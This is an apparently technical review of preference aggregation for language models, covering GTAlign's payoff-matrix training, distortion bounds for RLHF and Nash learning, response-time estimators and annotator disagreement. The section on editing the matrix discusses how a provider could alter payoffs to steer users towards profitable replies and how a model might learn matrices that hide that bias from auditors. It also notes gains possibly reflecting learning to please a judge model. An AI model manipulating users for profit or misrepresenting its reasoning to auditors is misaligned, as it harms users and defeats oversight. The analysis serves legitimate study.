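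The published training prompt instead tells the model to discard any combination that another one beats for both sides, then pick the one with the highest *sum* of the two payoffs, with ties going to the user. The sum and the geometric mean pick the same combination in this matrix, but they can disagree. If the user's question is certain to be vague, the sum favours an answer plus question (4 against 2 for a direct answer), while the geometric mean favours a direct answer (1 against 0). The prompt also allows negative payoffs, for which a geometric mean makes little sense. So the geometric mean determines the training reward, but the model's written reasoning may follow another rule.

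### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Zhu and colleagues call their example a classic prisoner's dilemma. They argue that an ordinary conversation settles on a vague question and a direct answer, which gives each side a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3. They say the model should give up a point in the short term by asking a clarifying question, so that the user supplies the detail and the model can give the reply that is best for both.

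The payoffs support only part of this. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024), which tests language models on standard games, states the condition for a prisoner's dilemma as $T > R > P > S$. These are a player's payoffs for defecting against a cooperator ($T$), for mutual cooperation ($R$), for mutual defection ($P$), and for cooperating with a defector ($S$). To apply the condition, leave out the clarifying question for a moment. Cooperation then means a detailed question from the user and an answer plus question from the model:

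| Situation | User's payoff | Model's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates ($T$) | 4 | 1 |
| Both cooperate ($R$) | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect ($P$) | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates while the other defects ($S$) | 0 | 0 |

Only the user's payoffs fit the condition. The model does best when both cooperate, as is typical of a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Only the user gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, since asking a vague question raises the user's payoff from 3 to 4.

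Zhu and colleagues find that the game's only equilibrium is a vague question and a direct answer. This means it isn't a coordination game either, because in a coordination game the good outcome would also be an equilibrium, and the players would only need to reach it. Restoring the clarifying question as a possible reply doesn't change this, because the model would always do better on average by choosing between its other two replies with a coin toss.

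The result depends on who moves first. The equilibrium above assumes that both sides choose at the same time, but people normally write a question before the assistant answers. With these payoffs, the user can expect a detailed question to get an answer plus a question, worth 3, and a vague question to get a direct answer, worth 1. The user will therefore ask the detailed question, and both sides get 3 without any special training.

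If the model moves first, giving an answer plus a question encourages a vague reply and leaves the model with a payoff of 0. A direct answer and a clarifying question each give the model 1, but the clarifying question gives the user 2 instead of 1. Asking therefore helps the user without lowering the model's payoff, so the case for a clarifying question is stronger than in the original argument, where asking is a sacrifice for the model.

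Zhu and colleagues define the rows as what the user may do in the *next* turn, so the model moves first. Their training prompt, however, has the model classify the question the user has already asked. On that reading, the user has no move left and the model is only choosing the best reply to a given question.

Even when the user still has a move to make, GTAlign finds the best combination of moves instead of looking for an equilibrium. It then plays the model's part and assumes the user will play theirs. That can be a sensible way to treat someone who wants help, but it makes GTAlign more a method for maximising the two parties' welfare than one for strategic play.

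### How GTAlign rewards a reply

The payoffs in the matrix are the model's own estimates. For training, Zhu and colleagues calculate user welfare $U$ and LLM welfare $L$ separately from the finished output and reward the model with $\sqrt{UL}$. Both are weighted averages:

| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in LLM welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Length of the reply | 0.2 | 0.2 |
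| Delay from long reasoning | 0.3 | none |
| Correct format for the reasoning | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff matrix | none | 0.2 |

The length score is highest for user replies of 100 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and LLM replies of 500 to 1,500 tokens.

The score for the matrix rewards the model for solving its own matrix correctly, as judged by another language model, and for giving the user and the LLM different payoffs within each combination. It doesn't measure whether the payoffs accurately estimate what the user would gain.

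Zhu and colleagues added the requirement for different payoffs because the model had begun to assign both sides the same payoff in every combination. They regard this as a failure because the model then can't distinguish cooperation from conflict. But an assistance game assumes identical payoffs, so the model had in effect moved towards that kind of game, and training pushed it back towards one in which the two sides' interests differ.

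### What the tests found

The main experiments use a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained first to imitate good examples and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The prompts came from four datasets: 2,000 difficult mathematics problems, 1,000 writing requests based on Medium articles, 3,000 factual questions from Ambig-QA, many of them ambiguous, and 3,000 prompts from WildGuard, some of them harmful. Zhu and colleagues held back a tenth of each dataset for testing. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the quality of the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that this particular judge rates highly.

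The GTAlign paper compares its model with models trained on user welfare alone, on LLM welfare alone, and on an equal mix of the two. GTAlign had the highest $\sqrt{UL}$, the geometric mean of user and LLM welfare, on all four datasets, and beat the best alternative on each by an average of 7.2%. On three other datasets it hadn't trained on, the average lead was 10.5%. Answer quality on those three rose by 7.4% on average, but nearly all of the gain came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Quality rose by only about 1% on the new mathematics problems, and on conversational questions GTAlign scored about 2% below the model trained on user welfare alone.

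A higher $\sqrt{UL}$ doesn't always mean that users are better off. The two middle columns of this table compare what users got from each kind of training, and the last two give LLM welfare:

| Dataset | User welfare, user-only training | User welfare, GTAlign | LLM welfare, user-only training | LLM welfare, GTAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.519 | 0.611 |
| Medium | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.753 |
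| Ambig-QA | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| WildGuard | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.442 | 0.824 |

Training on user welfare alone produced higher user welfare than GTAlign on three of the four datasets, although the difference on Medium is tiny. Average user welfare across all four was 0.584 with user-only training and 0.540 with GTAlign.

GTAlign's lead in combined welfare therefore depends on LLM welfare, 40% of which is a score for writing and solving the matrix in the form that GTAlign requires. The user-only model had no incentive to use that form and did so in only 8% to 20% of its outputs, while GTAlign did so nearly every time. By a rough calculation, if the user-only model received full marks for format and nothing else changed, its $\sqrt{UL}$ on Medium would rise from 0.56 to about 0.62, ahead of GTAlign's 0.59. It would roughly match GTAlign on mathematics and trail by only two or three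 hundredths on the other two datasets.

The judge did, however, rate GTAlign's answers higher than the user-only model's on every dataset, with the largest gap on WildGuard (0.98 against 0.73). If its answers were better but its user welfare was still lower, GTAlign must have lost points for length or delay, which make up the other half of that score. Someone who cares mainly about quality could reasonably prefer GTAlign and fault the user-welfare formula.

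Zhu and colleagues also compared the two models case by case. On WildGuard, GTAlign was better for one side and no worse for the other in 252 of 298 cases, while the user-only model had the same advantage in 6. These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages, which show users doing worse under GTAlign by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since users did no worse in those 252 cases, they would have had to lose more than 0.8 on average in the other 46. One of the two sets of figures may contain a mistake, so the WildGuard comparison deserves some caution.

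The experiments also tested the original motivation, clarifying questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model handled 55% of the Ambig-QA questions properly, meaning it answered the clear ones and, for the ambiguous ones, either asked for clarification or covered several interpretations. GTAlign raised this to 93% and the user-only model reached 91%, a gap that could easily be chance with about 300 test questions. Almost all of the improvement seems to come from rewarding good handling of ambiguity. No model in the comparison received GTAlign's reward without the instruction to write a matrix, so it's unclear whether the matrix helps at all. The user-only model rarely wrote it in the required form and did nearly as well.

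Zhu and colleagues also asked three people to rate answers from 1 to 5, using 20 questions sampled from each dataset. GTAlign received an average of 4.15, compared with 3.73 for the model trained only to imitate good examples and 3.46 for the original model. But the study left out the model trained on user welfare, so it didn't test whether giving the LLM a payoff helps users. Ratings also rose with $\sqrt{UL}$, with a correlation of 0.77, but answer quality contributes to both $U$ and $L$, so the correlation could appear even if raters cared only about quality.

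The choice of weights adds further uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues changed each weight by 0.1 and report little change in how many answers match or beat the best available trade-offs between the two sides. Their table of user weights lists two settings twice, and the repeated results differ by two to three percentage points, so differences of that size between settings are probably noise. None of these variations removes LLM welfare altogether, which would be a more important test.

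### Whose interest is "LLM welfare"?

Zhu and colleagues describe LLM welfare as what matters from the model's perspective, such as faithfulness, formatting and efficiency. They don't argue that a model with three billion parameters has a life that can go well or badly, and their method doesn't depend on that being true. The term could refer to someone else's interests, most obviously those of the company that runs the assistant.

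The best argument for giving the assistant a separate payoff is that the company has its own interests in the conversation, because it pays for the computing and charges for the service. These interests will influence assistants whether or not anyone writes them down, so the case for making trade-offs between users explicit applies to them too. An assistance game has no obvious place for a company that wants to save money at the user's expense. It could include the cost of computing in the shared payoff, but that would treat the company's costs as if the user cared about them.

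The weights don't describe a company's interests very well, though. Users want answer quality too, and format and a correctly solved matrix are useful only to GTAlign itself. The remaining factor is length, and the LLM's preferred range is longer than the user's. But Zhu and colleagues observe that a company selling subscriptions would want shorter replies, since it receives the same fee however much it generates.

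This weakens the argument for the geometric mean, which is that it favours whichever side has less. Fairness is a good reason to protect a party that can be neglected. But when a model gives an excellent answer in the wrong format, $\sqrt{UL}$ lowers its reward for breaking a formatting rule, and it's hard to see whom that protects. It would be clearer to call $L$ a set of technical requirements and ask how much user welfare each is worth.

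### Editing the matrix

The company's interest is much clearer in how GTAlign adapts to pricing. According to Zhu and colleagues, users with a subscription don't mind how many tokens the model writes, while the company wants fewer. When the company charges by the token, users want fewer tokens and the company earns more from longer answers. A developer can adapt a trained model to a change in pricing without retraining it. The developer stops the model just after it has written the payoff matrix, subtracts a token cost from the user's payoffs, puts the edited matrix back, and lets the model continue. In their example, the model asks a clarifying question under a subscription but answers directly when the user pays by the token.

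The same procedure can work against users. Suppose the LLM estimates that a direct answer is worth 3 to the user and 2 to itself, while an answer followed by a question is worth 2.5 and 2. It will give the direct answer. A company that profits from longer conversations could add 1 to the LLM's payoff for every reply that ends with a question. The answer with a question then has the higher sum, 5.5 to 5, and the higher geometric mean, so the user gets the worse reply even though the user's own payoffs haven't changed.

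Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could redefine the payoffs to steer users towards conversations that are more profitable than helpful. Their first reply is that the geometric mean is a safeguard, because it approaches zero when the user's welfare does. That rules out only extreme neglect. In the example, the geometric mean rises even though the user loses a sixth of the payoff. The safeguard also disappears if the model follows the printed prompt and adds the payoffs, since a large enough gain for the company can then outweigh any loss to the user.

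Their second reply is that the matrix makes the trade-off visible, so outsiders can audit it and hold the company responsible. This is an advantage over a reward model, which would spread a commercial bias across billions of parameters. An auditor who could compare the matrix before and after the edit would know exactly what the company had changed.

How much this helps depends on what the auditor can see. Users receive only the final reply, so someone would have to make the company disclose the rest. Even then, the matrix wouldn't show the weights in the training reward. A company could raise the weight on a commercial goal during training, and the model might learn to write matrices that make the profitable reply look best for everyone. An auditor would then find a consistent matrix with no sign of editing.

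Auditing is useful only if the matrix determines the reply. A judge model checked whether GTAlign's analysis named a suitable action from its own matrix, and average scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 across the four datasets. The check was lenient, because an analysis that named one acceptable action got full marks even if it also named wrong ones. It shows that the model can usually identify a suitable action from its own matrix, but not that a different matrix would have led to a different reply. The pricing edit is better evidence, since changing the payoffs did change the reply, but Zhu and colleagues present it as a case study and give no success rate. They also caution that abrupt changes to the payoffs could make the model's replies erratic.

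### How steady are a model's judgements about welfare?

GTAlign relies on the model to estimate what each reply is worth to the user. If small changes in the instructions change these estimates, the payoff matrix will change too, even when nobody deliberately edits it.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models weigh people's interests in a different setting. Twenty leading models of the time distributed work among 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each of the 63 simulations contained 50 tasks, and the allocator could reassign a task that a recipient had failed. Receiving a task counts as a benefit, much like a job offer. Efficiency is the number of tasks solved relative to their cost. Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and close to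 1 when one gets them all. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency, so, like GTAlign's reward, it falls to zero if either factor does.

Most models favoured efficiency and left the work very unevenly distributed, though the extent depended on their instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and other models' fairness also fell. In GTAlign, the model is instructed to write only two to five sentences of reasoning before the matrix, and training penalises long reasoning. A similar effect could therefore occur there, but nobody seems to have tested this.

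Incentives written into the prompt had the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues told the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked models that equal distributions would earn a reward or that unequal ones would bring a penalty. Either message raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threatened penalty raised fairness from 0.49 to 0.72. Appeals to the value of fairness had a weaker effect. A model that changes its allocation so readily when threatened might also change its payoffs when instructed by a company or prompted by a user who has learned what to write.

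Simple rules did better than the models' own judgement. A rule that gave each task to the recipient who had received the fewest so far, with ties going to the most efficient, scored 36.5, while the best model scored 30.1. Choosing recipients at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. These results partly reflect the scoring formula, which heavily rewards an equal distribution, and the models weren't told to follow a fixed rule. But they support one claim of the assistance-game view, that if a developer knows which trade-off is right, building it into the objective is safer than hoping the model will strike the same balance every time.

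The benchmark is only indirect evidence about assistants, because dividing work among 12 programs is unlike deciding whether a runner wants a paragraph of reasons. Newer models may also be more consistent. Still, it is a reason to test whether GTAlign produces the same matrix when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

### More than two players

An assistant increasingly deals with other AI agents as well as with its user. It might negotiate with a shop's agent or share a task with several others. Zhu and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work. *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) proposes a game-theoretic framework for systems of many language-model agents.

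What each payoff represents matters even more when there are more agents. If two agents each represent a person, a welfare function can weigh those people's interests against each other. But if every agent also has its own payoff, in GTAlign's sense, a user whose task involves ten agents could be one party among eleven. Equal weighting would then give the only person one eleventh of the total weight. An assistance game avoids this by counting only people's payoffs, but its designers must still decide what an assistant should do when its user's goal conflicts with someone else's.

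## What comparisons can reveal about welfare

Designers need to know how much each answer is worth to whichever people they decide to count. The utilities in the ankle example were invented, but a real developer usually has only comparisons, and many different sets of utilities can fit the same comparisons equally well.

Here are two such sets for the one-line verdict (A), the verdict with reasons (B) and the two-page survey (C). Utilities now run from 0 to 1, and each group ranks the answers as before.

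| Share of users | Profile 1: A, B, C | Profile 2: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Average | 0.54, 0.735, 0.335 | 0.765, 0.52, 0.375 |

In profile 1, the 55% like A only slightly more than B, and everyone else finds A nearly useless. In profile 2, the 55% get little from B, and everyone else finds A acceptable. If people always pick the answer they rank higher, both profiles produce the same comparisons, even though B has the highest average in profile 1 and A does in profile 2.

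As before, a single reward fitted to an even mix of the three answers favours B, and the equilibrium is always A. The single reward is therefore wrong for profile 2, where it achieves 68% of the best average, and the equilibrium is wrong for profile 1, where it achieves 73%. A cleverer method wouldn't help, because the data is the same for both populations.

### Mistakes carry information

Real people are less consistent than this, which is useful. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with a choice sharpness of $\eta = 5$. They pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but if the gap is only 0.2, they pick the better answer 73% of the time.

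In profile 1, many of the 55% who barely prefer A now pick B by mistake, so A's win rate over B drops from 55% to 42%. In profile 2, people who barely prefer B make most of the mistakes, so A's win rate rises to 65%. The single reward and the equilibrium now both choose correctly in each profile, B in profile 1 and A in profile 2.

Random slips give some extra weight to people who care more, because the votes of people who hardly care largely cancel out. But the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so this weight doesn't increase in proportion to how much people care. Someone with a utility gap of 0.6 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and someone with a gap of 1 can't be much more reliable, although they have more at stake.

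A straight line would solve the problem. If the chance of picking $y$ over $y'$ were $\tfrac12 + k\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))$ for each person $i$, the win rate would be

$$P(y\succ y') = \tfrac12 + k\,\big(\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y)-\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y')\big)$$

and the developer could read the difference in average utility straight off the votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other curve, win rates can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average, even if there are only two answers and unlimited comparisons.

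For example, suppose 20% of users value answer S at 1 and answer T at 0, while the other 80% value S at 0 and T at 0.1. With a sharpness of 5, the first group nearly always picks S and the second group picks it 38% of the time, so S has a win rate of 50% (to within a tenth of a percentage point). The win rate would be the same if all users were indifferent between S and T, or if the values of S and T were swapped. Yet in the original population, S has an average utility of 0.20 and T only 0.08.

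Other welfare functions require even more information from the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) examines which rules for combining the rewards of different types of people rank answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the observed preferences. Under weak conditions, any rule that does this must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This rules out Nash welfare and maximin. The average is affine, but as S and T show, this doesn't make it identifiable from pooled win rates.

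### How much welfare can be lost

How much it matters not to know the best answer depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. At a distortion of 2, users in the worst case get half the average utility they could have had. The analysis covers one prompt with a finite list of answers. Each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same sharpness for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues write the sharpness as β, which in this report stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) The main results also assume unlimited comparisons, though the paper gives error terms for finite samples.

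If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

for long lists of answers. The proof hides one good answer among many mediocre ones. Add 98 more answers to the S and T example, all worth exactly as much as T to every user. Any two of the 100 answers now split the vote evenly, so the developer's data are just coin tosses. Whatever a method does with them, it must pick some answer no more than 1% of the time, and that answer could be S. The method then delivers an average of about 0.081 when 0.20 was possible, or 41% of the best. With more answers and a smaller stake for the majority, this falls towards the theoretical limit, which for a sharpness of 5 is a distortion of 2.53, or about 39% of the best average.

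Nash learning matches this limit exactly. The proof is short and depends on how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the chord that joins its two ends. With a sharpness of 5, the tangent has a slope of 1.25 and the chord a slope of 0.493. For negative gaps the picture is reversed. Since no utility is negative, this gives an upper limit for each person's choice probability, and averaging over people gives

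$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y) - 0.493\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y')$$

The same inequality holds for policies. Let $y$ come from the equilibrium policy and $y'$ from the policy with the highest average. No policy beats the equilibrium policy, so the left side is at least zero. The highest average is therefore at most $1.25/0.493 = 2.53$ times the equilibrium policy's average.

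A single reward without a KL penalty selects the Borda winner, and its guarantee is worse than that of Nash learning. The Borda winner and the best answer are both scored against the comparison pool and may never be compared directly, so Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, which squares the upper bound. They also construct populations that show the guarantee really is worse. In these populations, one answer makes up nearly the whole pool, and the answer that narrowly beats it wins even though a third answer has a much higher average.

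Putting numbers into their formulas gives:

| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning (the best possible) | Distortion of a single reward, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

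The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable. When people make many mistakes, their choices follow the nearly straight middle of the curve, and a developer with enough data can recover averages quite well. When they make none, their choices depend only on how they rank the answers. Results for voting without random mistakes have long been much worse. The Borda count has infinite distortion, and even the best randomised rules do worse as the number of candidates grows.

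Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick the worst possible answer over the best about 1% of the time. That rate corresponds to a sharpness of about 4.6, which gives Nash learning a distortion of 2.34. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

I would be careful with these ratios because they depend on where the utility scale has its zero. In the S and T example, S is worth 2.5 times as much as T on average, but the gap is only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding 1 to every utility would shrink the ratio to 1.11. The ratio comes closest to its limit when even the best answer is worth almost nothing to the average user, but the gap is largest in other cases. For example, if just under 42% of users value S at 1 and the rest value T at 0.35, the vote is still even and the ratio falls to about 2, but the gap grows to 0.21.

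### When the policy has to stay near the reference

In practice, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, so a fair test compares the trained policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference. By this standard, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee for any reference policy, any limit on the distance from it and any mix of comparisons. RLHF and DPO do much worse, with a worst-case distortion that grows exponentially with sharpness.

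An example adapted from the proof shows how this happens. Suppose that $\eta = 10$ and there are three answers:

- An excellent answer is worth 1 to nearly everybody.
- A fair answer is worth 0.1 to the same people.
- A niche answer is worth 1 to one user in about 2,200 and nothing to anyone else.

The reference policy gives the fair and niche answers half the time each and the excellent one almost never. The KL limit rules out the excellent answer but allows any mix of the other two. The fair answer is better than the niche one. Its average utility is about 220 times as high, and 73% of users pick it when they compare the two.

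But suppose that nearly all the answers in the comparison pool are copies of the excellent one. The scores of the fair and niche answers then depend almost entirely on comparisons with the excellent answer, which they almost always lose. The niche answer wins about 5 in 10,000 of these comparisons, because a few people love it, and the fair answer wins about 3.5 in 10,000. The fitted reward therefore ranks the niche answer higher, and RLHF trains the policy to give it nearly every time. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the 73% directly, however rare that comparison is in the data.

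The example depends on an extreme mismatch, since the pool consists almost entirely of an answer that the model never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. The paper analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to fixed limits. In a representative case, the distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits how far an answer's log-probability in the pool can differ from its log-probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, RLHF matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

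This is a strong defence of the standard method, since developers can control the mismatch. The pool and the reference policy will be close if developers collect comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train, but may be far apart if they reuse a public data set of answers from other models. Even then, according to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. "Up to a constant factor" still allows Nash learning a better guarantee, but the difference is much smaller than an exponential one.

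The results so far mostly assume that developers draw the two answers in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the distortion of RLHF under a KL limit can be arbitrarily large at any sharpness, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. They think this should also worry people who use Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs aren't independent draws. In principle, the top model could be far less useful to the average user than one below it.

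### Worst cases and real users

These numbers don't estimate how much the users of a real assistant lose. A distortion of 2.53 means the method does that badly for at least one possible population. In the two ankle profiles with a sharpness of 5, both methods choose the best answer, so no welfare is lost. The theory of Gölz and colleagues also treats each prompt separately, which leaves out errors a model makes when it generalises from one prompt to another.

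Measuring the actual loss is difficult because it requires users' utilities, which ordinary preference data don't contain. There is some evidence from a different kind of choice, between money now and money later. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on simulated data and on a data set of such choices made by people. Estimates of the average preference from choices alone improved with more data only up to a point, and a bias remained. This confirms that the bias can occur in real human choices, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be for an assistant.

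### Asking each person more than once

The lower bound assumes one comparison per anonymous person. Suppose half the users strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones. With one comparison each, the vote splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared. But if each person answers two similar questions, people with strong preferences will nearly always choose the same length both times, while people who don't care will do so only half the time. A developer who knows which choices came from the same person can therefore tell a divided population from an indifferent one.

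Halpern and colleagues describe two results from 2026, one by Keertana Chidambaram and co-authors and the other by Luise Ge and co-authors. Both assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Chidambaram and co-authors also assume Bradley–Terry choices, while Ge and co-authors assume that people always pick the answer they value more. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person isn't enough to tell which of two answers a more egalitarian welfare function would favour. With two comparisons per person and mild structural conditions, a developer can work out the whole distribution of types in the population and optimise for any welfare function.

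The S and T example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose each user compares S with two different answers that are worth the same as T. The 20% who love S pick it both times, while the others waver, so 62% of users pick S either both times or neither time, compared with 50% in an indifferent population. The developer can therefore tell that opinions about S are divided. But the figure would also be 62% if 20% of users hated S and 80% mildly liked it, which would make S the worst answer on average. A third comparison would distinguish the two cases, because 24% of users would pick S all three times if a minority loved it and 19% if a minority hated it. If utility depends on known features, varied questions can also supply the missing information, because the same feature weights must explain all of a person's choices.

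Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound applies to every method that gives little probability to a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer by a majority. These methods include the Borda count and Nash learning. To beat the bound, a method must sometimes favour an answer that a minority cares about strongly, even though it loses every majority vote. Many developers would find that hard to defend to their users, even if it raised average utility.

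People can also pick the best of three answers. Halpern and colleagues report that 2026 work by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors shows that this makes preferences almost completely identifiable in a model with hidden utilities, again under structural conditions. But if people never made mistakes, neither these choices nor repeated comparisons would distinguish the two ankle profiles. The best-of-three choices would be 55% A, 40% B and 5% C in both, and each person's full ranking would be the same too. Information about intensity would then have to come from something other than choices among these three answers.

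Linking comparisons can take little extra work. Each ranking OpenAI collected for InstructGPT already contained several comparisons from one person, so a developer would only have to keep them together instead of pooling the pairs.

### Using the time people take

Echenique and colleagues get information about how strongly each person prefers an answer from a single choice by recording how long it took. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology and neuroscience. A person comparing two answers gathers noisy evidence, and the running total drifts towards the better answer at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in utility. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary $b$ on either side. The chance of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(2bv)$, so without the timing, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness $2b$.

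People decide faster when they care more. With $b = 2.5$ (a sharpness of 5), someone with a utility gap of 1 takes 2.5 units of time on average and someone with a gap of 0.1 takes 6.1. In the S and T example, the people who pick S therefore take 4.7 units on average, compared with 6.1 for those who pick T. The vote is even, but the difference in speed shows that the people with stronger preferences prefer S.

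To turn this into an estimate, let $z_i$ be $+1$ if person $i$ picks the first answer and $-1$ otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the time they take. The average difference in utility is estimated by

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

The weight $w_b$ is large for quick choices and small for slow ones. With $b = 2.5$, a choice has weight 2.1 if it takes 1 unit of time, 0.6 if it takes 2.5 units, and 0.07 if it takes 6. Echenique and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any distribution of preferences, and that no other smooth weight has this property.

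Developers don't know the boundary $b$ in advance, but they can estimate it from the fastest responses. Even people with strong preferences need some time to reach the boundary, so developers can infer how far away it is from how rare very quick choices are. This works only if utility differences have an upper limit or very large ones are rare enough. The estimate of average utility then converges to the true value as more people respond. If utility is a weighted sum of features, a similar method finds the population's average weights from comparisons between many different answers. In the tests on simulated and real choices, it did as well as a version that knew the boundary.

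The method recovers only the average utility. A developer who wants to maximise Nash welfare or protect the worst-off group still needs to know how utility varies between people.

Response times are also harder to use with assistants because they include reading time, which varies with the length of the answer and the speed of the reader. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time that isn't spent deciding, but for long answers that could be most of the recorded time. The usual data sets for training assistants don't record response times, so developers would have to collect them before anyone could test how well the adjustment works.

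The most important assumption is that everybody has the same boundary, meaning the amount of evidence they want before deciding. Echenique and colleagues present their method as a way around Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of basic requirements. The method avoids the theorem by using utilities that can be compared between people, but they are comparable only if the boundary is shared. Someone with a boundary of 1.25 and a utility gap of only 0.1 decides in about 1.6 units of time, faster than a more careful person with a gap of 1. Anyone using the method would then mistake haste for a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for this too, but it is impossible to tell from a single timed choice whether a particular person felt strongly or was just in a hurry.

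## Whether real preferences are cyclic, and whether equilibrium training performs better

One argument for Nash learning assumes that real preferences contain cycles, which no single reward can reproduce. Wu and colleagues write that human preferences are often cyclic. This claim is easy to confuse with two others that have better evidence. The first is that people often disagree about which answer is better, but majority preferences can still form a consistent order when they do. The second is that a single judge may contradict itself between comparisons because it judges badly.

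### How much people disagree

Measuring disagreement requires several people to judge the same pair of answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets of this kind. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and marked whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. A pair counted as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. (The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who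 trains on it sees a more harmonious population than the real one.)

Most of this disagreement has causes other than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of divergent pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, cited in 38% of the divergent pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting and unclear prompts were each cited in at least a fifth of the pairs in both data sets. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or cared less about, were cited in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Deciding why annotators disagreed takes some guesswork, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

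Reward models mostly fail to distinguish pairs of answers that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between the rewards it gave the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.34 when they were strongly split, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. (These are absolute differences, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel out.) Training on every annotator's label separately didn't solve the problem. In theory, an unrestricted fit would give an evenly split pair a gap near zero, but a real network has to predict from the text which pairs people would split on. Their remedy keeps the reward but makes it a distribution, whose spread shows how much people are likely to differ.

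Training a preference model for Nash learning would require the same guess from the same labels. The model could represent a 50–50 split, but so could a single reward function, by scoring the two answers equally.

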